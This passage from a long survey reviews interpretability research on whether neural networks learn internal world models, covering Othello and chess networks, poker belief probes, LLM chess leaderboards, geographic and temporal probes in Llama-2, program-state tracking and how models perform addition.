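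The probe's success also has limits. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from it added a 1/r² term to a leftover expression involving distance and mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies the masses. Vafa and colleagues had already objected that probing can't show which of several readable descriptions a network uses. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) give a simple example from control in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They added noise to the next-state predictions of a perfect simulator of a cart that swings up a pole. Probes could still read the current state perfectly, but plans made with the simulator got worse.

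For Othello-GPT, the editing experiments show that the network uses the board, but only in the task for which it was trained.

### Several rule sets in one network

The *MetaOthello* team changed the rules instead of the task. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on two games at once, with 20 million transcripts of each, and nothing in a transcript states which game it comes from. The games were:

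- Classic, which is ordinary Othello.
- NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed row.
- DelFlank, which has a different starting position. Players may place a disc next to any of their own, and they remove enclosed discs instead of flipping them.
- Iago, which is ordinary Othello with scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square in Classic stands for another square in Iago.

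The networks learned both games almost perfectly. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction, every network scored above 0.98.

The team then trained separate linear probes for each game and compared the directions they had learned. The directions for the same square and content were nearly identical in Classic and NoMidFlip, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but less similar in Classic and DelFlank, at about 0.67. Even so, editing a DelFlank board with the Classic probe steered the network's moves nearly as well as using the DelFlank probe, so the same board directions work under different rules.

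For Classic and Iago, the similarity was only 0.03, no better than chance. But one set of directions could still be a rotated copy of the other, so the team looked for a single rotation that would bring all 192 Classic directions as close as possible to the Iago ones. After the rotation, the similarity was 0.98.

This figure needs a baseline because a rotation in 512 dimensions is very flexible, with 130,816 adjustable angles compared with the 98,304 numbers that make up one set of directions. Even when the team shuffled the directions at random, the best rotation brought the similarity to 0.68, though the real result is well above that.

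Better evidence comes from a test on games that the team had not used to find the rotation. They calculated a single rotation from the network's activations, pooled across all layers. They then gave the network new Classic games and rotated its activations partway through its layers. The network then predicted the right moves in Iago's scrambled tokens almost perfectly, whichever layer they rotated, except the last. Without the rotation, its predictions were far worse than random guessing. The network's later layers can thus use a board representation that came from either set of tokens, as long as it is rotated correctly.

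### Choosing between the rules

Sharing one board representation creates a problem when the same moves produce different boards in the two games. If a move encloses three discs, all three flip in Classic, but the middle one keeps its colour in NoMidFlip. The transcript can remain legal in both games for many more moves while the boards differ. The best prediction is then a mixture of the legal moves in each game, weighted by how likely each game is.

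The team found that the network handles squares where the two games imply different contents by making a small addition to the shared board. The MLP in the fourth layer adds a signal almost exclusively on these squares, and the signal is stronger where the games disagree more often, with a correlation of 0.975. One attention head in the fifth layer passes the information on, and that layer's MLP processes it further. Disabling this head weakened the network's record of which game it was in about ten times as much as disabling the next most important head in the layer.

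The team tested whether this circuit selects the rules by steering it on transcripts that fitted both games. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, the share on Classic moves was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when the team pushed towards Classic and 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. A similar push on the next most important head changed nothing.

The result was different for Classic and DelFlank. Their legal moves diverge so quickly that, of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in Classic after ten moves. On longer transcripts that fit both, the network settles on Classic early, and probes then read the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. The network keeps track of both boards when doing so often helps it predict moves in its training data, and otherwise largely drops one.

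### Shared boards without transfer

These results count against the idea that a network must learn a separate, unrelated set of tricks for every game. They don't show transfer, which would mean that learning ordinary Othello first helps a network pick up NoMidFlip more quickly. The *MetaOthello* networks saw 20 million games of each kind during the same training run, so both games shaped the shared board from the start.

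An earlier Othello experiment shows that the two can come apart. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, kept the rules fixed and wrote the games in artificial "languages", each with its own tokens for the squares. They trained a probe on one language and applied it to another. With no tokens in common, it read 53% of squares correctly, and with four shared tokens it read 97%. (The 53% doesn't prove that the boards were unrelated, since a probe would also fail if one board were a rotated copy of the other, as with Iago.)

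To test transfer, Hua and colleagues then trained networks in two languages on games that all began with the same three moves. Next they fine-tuned the networks on games with any opening, but in only one of the languages. The networks improved in that language and got worse in the other, even when the two languages shared almost the same board representation. Improvement carried over only when the researchers had trained the network to predict moves in a single set of output tokens, whichever language the game was in.

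NoMidFlip would be a good test of how much retraining a network trained only on Classic needs when the rules change. The two games have the same condition for a legal move and differ only in what happens to rows of three or more enclosed discs. If the network uses separate components to update the board and to find legal moves from it, it should need to relearn only part of how it updates the board. If its rules for flipping discs are as specific to particular squares as the A4 rule, it might have to correct them one line at a time.

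## What have models of chess and poker added?

Othello suits this kind of experiment unusually well. There is only one kind of disc, a program can generate as many random games as needed, and both players see the whole board. In chess, a square can hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour, and millions of human games are on record. In poker, no player sees all the cards, so predicting well depends on guessing the hidden ones.

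### Asking for the board by prompt

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues used only a transformer's predictions to test whether it keeps track of a chess position. They trained a 12-layer network on up to 200,000 games between strong players. Each move is two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands.

This notation lets an experimenter test what a network has tracked about the board by stopping the transcript in the middle of a move. In one example, the transcript contains three moves by each side, followed by the token f1, where White has a bishop. The bishop can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network's most probable next token is g1, it probably hasn't tracked that the piece is a bishop, because bishops don't move sideways. If it is g2, the network probably hasn't tracked the pawn on that square.

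The table shows how often the network named a legal landing square in 1,000 test positions, all reached by move sequences that were not in the training data.

| Training games | Piece that the player moved next | Another movable piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The network did worse on the other pieces probably because strong players seldom had a good reason to move them.

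To test whether the model tracked where pieces stood, the team trained another version on games in which a random 15% of moves also named the piece. Given a transcript and the letter for a knight, this version should output the square of a knight that can move. After training on 200,000 games, it was right 99.6% of the time even for pieces the player did not move next. It gave a legal destination for those pieces only 93.1% of the time. That task is harder because a legal destination also depends on the rules and on what stands in the way.

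The network also needed a long history. When the team limited attention to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, the score of the network trained on 50,000 games fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. The network has only the move history to work from, whereas a person looking at the board would hardly need it.

These tests use no probe, so nobody can object that the probe, rather than the network, produced the result. But the network's answers alone can't show whether it computes them from an internal board.

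### A board learned from human games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess and examined their internals. One had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. The networks processed the games one character at a time in ordinary chess notation. A move such as Nf3 gives the piece and its destination but usually not its starting square, so the network has to infer which knight can reach f3.

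The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and the smaller one 99.6%. Against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300 on the Elo scale of chess strength, the larger network scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not reproducing memorized games.

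Karvonen used linear probes with 13 possible answers per square, and followed the mine/yours coding by training separate probes for White's and Black's moves. The probes got 99.6% of squares right on the larger network, or roughly one wrong square in every four boards, and 99.1% on the smaller one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks.

He then edited the network's activations in 5,000 positions. In each, he found a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction, without changing the transcript. If the edit worked, the network should produce moves that are legal on a board without that piece. For the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

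This test is easier to pass than the one for the Othello edits, because an edit that only discouraged the network from moving one piece would score well. However, only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone, for example because another piece landed on its square. The edit therefore did more than discourage moves with that piece, but the evidence that the network used the altered board is weaker than it appears from the headline figure. The edits also blurred the network's record of other pieces.

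This model's success is relevant to the poor results from the championship version of Othello-GPT, including its failure to treat two routes to the same board alike. Karvonen suspected that the championship model had seen too few games. His chess collection was 120 times as large as the larger archive of human Othello games, and his result shows that a network can learn a usable representation of the board from human play. But chess is a different game, and he did not test his networks on different routes to the same position, so his result doesn't show that more games would have fixed the championship model.

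### How strong are these players?

Unlike random games, games between people also depend on the players' skill. A beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates how skilled the players are.

Karvonen trained a linear probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% on an untrained one. It worked best at the last layer, while the board was most readable at layer 12 of 16. He suggested that the network first computes the board and some candidate moves, and that its estimate of skill then affects which move it selects.

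To test whether the estimate affects the network's play, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations should make the network play better, and subtracting it should make the network play worse. The table gives the larger network's score against Stockfish's weakest setting, with 5,000 games per entry.

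| Start of the game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The skill probe may help explain the second row. It classified 99.4% of games that began with 20 random moves as games between weak players. If the network classified the players the same way, it would have predicted weak moves from then on, even though it could play better. Some of its bad play in strange positions was therefore probably accurate imitation of weak players.

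### Networks that still break the rules

Balogh and Jelasity trained a network with 86 million parameters on the same collection of human games. Its moves were legal at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. They then had the network play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. The network made an illegal move in about 39% of games that began from familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

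They also concluded that the board a probe decodes has no causal role in most of their networks. One reason was that when an opponent chose moves to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible, the networks made illegal replies in only about 6% of games, fewer than against an opponent moving at random. They also calculated which small changes to the activations would improve the decoded board and which would improve the predicted move. The two kinds of change pointed in almost perpendicular directions, as one would expect if the two tasks used separate parts of the activations.

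This does not necessarily contradict Karvonen, because the two experiments examined different parts of the network. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his smaller network, an edit at the fifth layer gave 85.5% legal moves on the altered board, while an edit at the last gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without any edit. Edits to Othello-GPT also fail near the output. By the last layer, the network has already used the board to choose a move, and a probe there may find only remnants of the board representation. Balogh and Jelasity's probe results are therefore weak evidence about the middle layers. Their attacks are a more serious problem for the claim that these networks have learned the exact rules.

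### Looking ahead in Leela

The clearest evidence that a chess network represents more than the current position comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a network with a search program that explores possible continuations. The network can also choose strong moves by itself in a single pass. It might do this by applying rules about the current position, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once, or by computing what will happen after the move.

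In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied 22,500 puzzles that a chess-playing network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In their main example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. The network receives only the position before the knight moves.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the team could alter one square's activations at a time. They made a small change to the starting position that affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed position into the original one and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

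In one of the later layers, the square where the third move would land was especially important. Interfering there lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside that square, the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest effect from any of the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

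These results count against the idea that the network relies only on rules about the current position, but they come from puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead. The team also did not work out the network's full method or test whether it compares several lines of play.

Even where look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the network output a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The signs of look-ahead were still present, but later layers shifted towards safer moves. When the team pushed the activations away from this preference, the network recovered the right answer in 71.7% of cases. The same network can evidently contain both an orderly method and rough preferences that sometimes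 override it.

Leela's network differs from Othello-GPT in its input and training target. It receives the position directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board from a transcript. It is trained to predict the moves ranked highest by Leela's search program, which explores continuations to find winning moves, rather than the next token in a recorded game. This training strongly encourages look-ahead, unlike training on random Othello moves. Leela therefore provides evidence about which procedures a transformer can learn, but little evidence about what it would learn from transcripts.

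### Hidden cards

In poker, even a perfect record of the public events doesn't determine the state of the game. The most a predictor can do is give each possible set of hidden cards a probability and average over them:

p(next | h) = Σ p(next | z, h) × p(z | h)

Here h is the history so far, z is a possible hidden state, and the sum runs over all such states. The probabilities p(z | h) make up the belief state. In Othello, the belief state is trivial because the moves leave only one possible board.

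In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in a network based on GPT-2. They trained it on more than two million simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which players combine private cards with cards everyone can see. The simulated players estimated their chances of winning and bet accordingly, each in a somewhat different style.

The team first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it correctly about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear one about 98%. The cards are known, so this tests ordinary state tracking. The gap between the probes also raises the same concern as the first Othello experiments, that a nonlinear probe may compute part of the answer itself.

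For the hidden part, the team masked all private cards except one player's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's equity, which measures the hand's chance of winning. The predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, so the probe captured roughly a third of the variation in those estimates (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

That is modest evidence for a belief about unseen cards. Equity reduces the belief state to a single number, and much of it depends on cards the player can see, since a pair of aces is usually a good hand whatever the other players hold. The signal was also strongest in the first layers and faded later, which could mean that the probe was detecting little more than the visible cards. A better test would keep the cards fixed and change only how the opponents bet. If the network represents the opponents' likely cards, a large raise should lower the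 equity that the probe decodes, and editing that representation should change the network's predictions. Kamel and colleagues relied on probes and did not report edits of this kind.

### The argument from illegal moves

Marcus used chess in his 2025 essay to argue that large language models have no world models. He writes that a model can play the opening by statistics, because thousands of games and web pages contain the same first moves. By the middle of the game, there are far too many positions for this to work, and the model's moves become worse and then illegal. He concludes that the models never form a proper representation of the board that they update after each move.

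In his best example, ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, and explained the rule well, but sometimes made its queen jump over one in a game. He also quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got OpenAI's o3 to play an illegal move after four moves in one game and six in another. Acher saw no apparent progress in chess among general reasoning models.

Marcus accepted the Othello result as solid, but wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had systematically derived a world model from a network anywhere else, including in more complicated games. Karvonen had published his chess model the year before. It shows that next-token training can produce an internal representation of a chessboard that researchers can read and edit. The network is small and trained only on chess, so it doesn't refute Marcus's claims about general language models.

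The failures Marcus describes were real. *LLM Chess* (2025) found that only the strongest reasoning models could consistently beat a player who moved at random, and gave o3, at its low reasoning setting, an Elo rating of 758. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reported illegal moves in 74.7% of positions for GPT-3.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5. Illegal moves became more frequent as positions became less like those in the training data, as Marcus's account predicts.

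Newer models play much better. The table shows a selection from chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, as of November 2026. The legal share counts only first attempts.

| Model | Released | Rating | Legal moves | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 47.8% | 299 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 86.9% | 204 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 99.6% | 118 |
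| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 99.2% | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 99.5% | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 98.2% | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 99.8% | 13 |

On this scale, a program that plays random legal moves has a rating of 400. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243 corresponds to roughly 2130 in over-the-board chess, the level of a strong club player, but with so few games the true figure could be 200 points higher or lower. Ratings also depend on the test. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) cites another leaderboard that rated GPT-6 Astra at 1531 on the same reasoning setting in October.

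Illegal moves have become rare, but if mistakes were independent, a model with a 99.5% legal-move rate would still attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of games in which it made 40 moves. A model with a 98.2% rate would do so in about half.

### What an illegal move can show

An illegal move proves that a player doesn't know the rules exactly or doesn't apply them reliably, but it doesn't show what caused the error. The player may have lost track of a piece, or may know the position but overlook that moving a pinned pawn exposes the king. A network may also compute a good move in its middle layers and then output a different one, as Leela's sometimes does.

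Balogh and Jelasity's work on chess networks helps distinguish illegal moves caused by a wrong representation of the board from those caused by a failure to use the representation. They checked whether each illegal move provoked by their board-confusing opponent would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. If wrong boards had caused the mistakes, many of the moves should have been legal there. For networks trained on the larger collections, only 2% to 19% were. So in most cases the activations still contained the information needed to reject the move, but the network failed to use it.

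The leaderboard can't test whether a model keeps track of the board, because chessbenchllm gives each model a diagram of the current position at every turn, along with the moves so far. An illegal move comes from misreading the diagram or misapplying the rules. The high legal rates therefore don't prove that these models could follow a game from the moves alone.

The difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is another reason for caution. The Instruct version, which continues a text instead of answering in a chat, played legally 99.6% of the time, while the chat version did so less than half the time. The two may differ in several ways, but anyone who had tested only the chat version would have badly underestimated what a model of that generation could do.

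Asking a model for the position is a more direct test. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 10 million games in which a network must give the exact board after a list of moves. It cites a 2025 benchmark by Cooper that asks the same of general language models. In Cooper's benchmark, a wrong board shows which piece the model lost track of, while a correct board followed by an illegal move suggests a problem with the rules.

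A model can also follow the rules of chess and still have trouble using them to answer an unfamiliar question. Pricope gave GPT-6 Astra 12 problems in retrograde chess, where the solver has to work out how a game reached a given position. Without tools, it failed to give the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts, and when it could run code it failed in 18. In one attempt, it built a legal game of 47 single moves and concluded that the 45-move game in the question was impossible, because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop. In one solution, however, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn gets there. The model had wrongly treated the order of events in its own game as the only possible one. Pricope chose most of the problems in light of earlier results, including the model's failures, so the totals don't indicate how it would do on typical retrograde problems.

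## What has been found inside large language models?

Nobody can list everything a large language model would have to represent, so researchers test whether it represents small parts of the world where they can check the answers, and geography was an early choice.

### A map inside Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a world model in the literal sense, a map of where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places, such as the Caspian Sea, through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token of its name. Other probes predicted when a historical figure died, when a song, film or book came out, and when a headline appeared in The New York Times.

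The table gives R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters.

| What the probe predicts | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Position of places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Position of places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Year of a historical figure's death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
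| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Date of a news headline | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the map could be in the probe rather than the model. If the model recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where each country lies and put every place at its country's centre. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. Leaving out the place's country raised this share from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% by chance. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a map.

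They also found single neurons that track dates or positions. In the smallest model, they fixed one "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences about when someone wrote a famous song, film or book. This changed the decade the model predicted. For position they only switched neurons off, which made the model worse at, for example, naming a town's climate type. They did not try the equivalent of flipping a disc, which would have been to move a city along the latitude direction and see whether the model's predictions about its climate or neighbours changed to match.

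Researchers at Anthropic later edited the representation of a single place. As Beckmann and Queloz recount, the researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when a text in any of several languages, or an image, refers to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The feature clearly affects the output, but the experiment does not show whether the model represents where the bridge is.

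### How much of the map is in the words

The strongest objection to the map came from Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*. He repeated the probing with static word vectors instead of the model's activations. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to occur with. He represented each place by averaging the vectors for the words in its name, so no network processed the name. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each standing for one particular place or person.

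| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Word associations alone can therefore predict much about places and dates. Barenholtz found, for instance, that the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising". The article vectors nearly match Llama-2-7B on dates, but the comparison unfairly favours them because each article is already matched to the right person or place, while Llama must identify it from the name.

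A high R² is also easier to reach than it seems. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes reached. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B. When Barenholtz left out a continent, every probe did worse than a constant guess.

His results also give the map some support. He removed everything from Llama's activations that a linear function could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude within countries. When he also removed what the activations shared with static word vectors, the correlation fell only to 0.46. So Llama has finer geographical information than the ordinary probe picks up, and most of it is not in the word vectors.

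*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a theory of why word statistics contain a map. How often the words for two places or two dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places or dates are. The theory uses this to derive circles for the months, curved lines for historical time and curved sheets for maps. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted such curved shapes to Llama 2-7b's activations, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data on release dates and American places. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) also reports that longitude appears to be encoded nonlinearly.

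If the theory is right, the map summarises both surface statistics and geography, because the statistics depend on where places are. The world-model and surface-statistics interpretations then predict much the same probe result. Othello separates them better, because Othello-GPT's activations reveal far more of the board than a description of the game that leaves out flips. Places also stay where they are, so a map cannot show whether a model tracks change.

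### Programs that move a robot

Running a program shows exactly how each step changes the state. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program, but never the grids in between. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 such texts, and it learned to write a correct program for 92.4% of new grid pairs.

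This is close to the exception Bender and Koller allowed for code with unit tests, but nobody had equipped this learner to recognise the tests.

Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote a program, to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. A linear probe was right about 63% of the time, and the largest nonlinear probe 82%. A nonlinear probe might work out these states itself by running the program, so Jin and Rinard designed a control. They gave the commands new meanings, recalculated where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to read those states from the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well.

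| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Smaller nonlinear | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger nonlinear | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes scored higher on the real meanings every time, so the activations match what the commands actually do better than they match the invented meanings. But the larger probe still scored 76% on invented meanings, which suggests that it computed much of the answer itself. The control may also be biased towards the real meanings, because the prompt contains the final grids, which give clues to the robot's earlier positions only under the rules that produced them. Jin and Rinard did not edit the robot's position in the activations to see whether the next command changed, so this is weaker evidence than the Othello experiments provide. It also comes from a small model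 trained on short programs without loops or conditions.

### Shuffles and boxes

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) then studied how a model computes a changing state in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using shuffles of three or five objects. (Belinda Li had also led the study of beakers and chests.) They took pretrained models, mainly Pythia with 160 million parameters, and trained them further to give the order of the objects after each of 100 shuffles.

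Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and undergo four moves: swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, swap the last two. Applying the moves one at a time gives BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. The general shortcut that Liu and colleagues described combines neighbouring moves first. Each pair of swaps moves the front object to the back, and doing that twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

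Some of the trained models appeared to use this shortcut. Using probes, researchers found that the share of sequences a model had solved grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. When they inserted activations from a different sequence, the results were also consistent with a method that doubles its reach at each layer.

Other models began by computing whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. An even number can lead from ABC only to ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number only to the other three orders, so this step ruled out half of the answers. The models then found the exact order by a method like that of the first models. Models with identical architecture and data could end up with either method, depending on the order of the training examples. Those that did not use the odd-even rule generally handled longer sequences better, though both kinds failed abruptly beyond a certain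 length.

This is good evidence that training can produce a compact method for tracking a state, and that a heuristic can be part of one. It has limited relevance to ordinary language, because the researchers trained the models on the correct state after every move. They also say that their tests look for signs each method must produce, and that finding those signs doesn't prove a model uses the method.

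Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested models not trained for the task and got quite different results. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that last word, probes on CodeLlama-13B identified whether an object was in the named box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box held each mentioned object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%).

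So the model collects what it needs about a box when asked about it, and does not seem to keep a list of all seven. If it worked through the changes in order, the box's earlier contents would show up in earlier layers, but they did not. To handle removals, the model attaches a kind of tag that suppresses the removed object everywhere. This should cause mistakes when someone moves a jar from one box to another. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of failure from the tag, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

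This is the clearest evidence for local rules in an ordinary language model. It need not conflict with the Othello results, since the legal moves in Othello depend on the whole board at every turn, while a story about boxes seldom requires the contents of all of them at once. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference from the shuffling models, which is that their texts name each object, so a model can look it up. Their probes were linear and read single tokens, so they could have missed a record spread across the text. The team checked the phrases that describe each change but did not find the updated contents there.

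A model may fail to use a fact in its answer even when a probe can read that fact from its activations. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia-1.4B lists of names paired with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one name. The fully trained model answered 32.3% of questions correctly. When the researchers shifted its activations away from the model's own answer and towards the probe's, without supplying the correct answer, accuracy rose to 75.3%. Early in training, the same edit slightly lowered accuracy.

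Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model that answers wrongly has not necessarily lost the right answer between its internal activations and its output. The scores it assigns to all the possible answers can still indicate the right one even when another scores highest. On questions with new wording that the model got wrong, a probe on its final activations did no better than one that used only those scores. Both did about as well as guessing among the six listed tasks, though they had only about 20 training examples per answer.

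### Beliefs about a hidden process

The closest recent equivalent of the Othello experiments uses strings of letters. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 40 random processes, each with hidden states that affect which letter comes next. They gave six open models, from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families, 20,000 letters from one process at a time. They invented 30 of the processes for the study, so the models had almost certainly not seen those in training.

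The best predictor keeps a belief state, as in poker: a probability for each hidden state. Suppose a machine has two states. In state 1 it prints F nine times out of ten, in state 2 only one time out of ten, and after each letter it switches state with probability 0.1. Someone who starts with no idea of the state and sees one F should think that the machine was in state 1 with probability 0.9. Allowing for a switch, the probability that it is in state 1 now is

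0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the probability that the next letter is F is

0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756

After a second F, the belief in state 1 rises to about 0.88.

Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from all six models, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the probes failed. In the two-state machine, the belief can be calculated from the probability of the next letter, so probing could not show which of the two the model represents. For three of the four families of processes, Balcells and colleagues chose cases where the belief contains information that the next-letter probabilities do not, and the probes recovered that extra information.

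They also edited the directions the probes had found. After targeted edits, the predictions were about as close to the true probabilities as the unedited model's were, but inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse. This is strong evidence that ordinary language models can form and use a representation of a process they have just encountered.

The main alternative explanation is that the models use a rule based on the last few letters. On most of the processes, the largest Qwen model predicted about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses the last four or five letters. A short memory may be enough to approximate the belief state in such a process, so a probe could score well on a model that uses only recent letters. However, Balcells and colleagues found that the activations usually contained better predictions than the models' final ones. The smallest model did worst, and on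 some processes was no better than a predictor that uses a single letter.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether models learn compact methods because it has a familiar one, which is to add the last digits, carry if necessary, and move on to the next ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined several open models, including Llama 3, and found nothing like this method. About 1.5% of the neurons in each of the later layers did most of the computation for short sums. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a first number in a certain range or an answer with a certain last digit, and raised the scores of the answers that fitted. Together they usually favoured the right answer, though no single neuron was reliable. Switching off the neurons whose patterns matched a sum reduced accuracy more than switching off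 others. The team named the method after the "bag of heuristics" in the 2024 Othello report.

A year later, Kantamneni and Tegmark described the same kind of computation more neatly in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, and found that all three represent a number by one direction that grows with its size and by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number a has the angle 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, for which there is a standard formula:

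cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

With 36 and 59, the four circles they used give the following.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

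The circle of 100 would be enough if the model could read it exactly. If the model can only place the sum between 91 and 99, the circle of 10 determines which number it is. Replacing a model's activations with a fitted version of these circles largely preserved the model's ability to add, so the models appear to use them. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish exactly how the layers turn the angles of two numbers into the angle of their sum.

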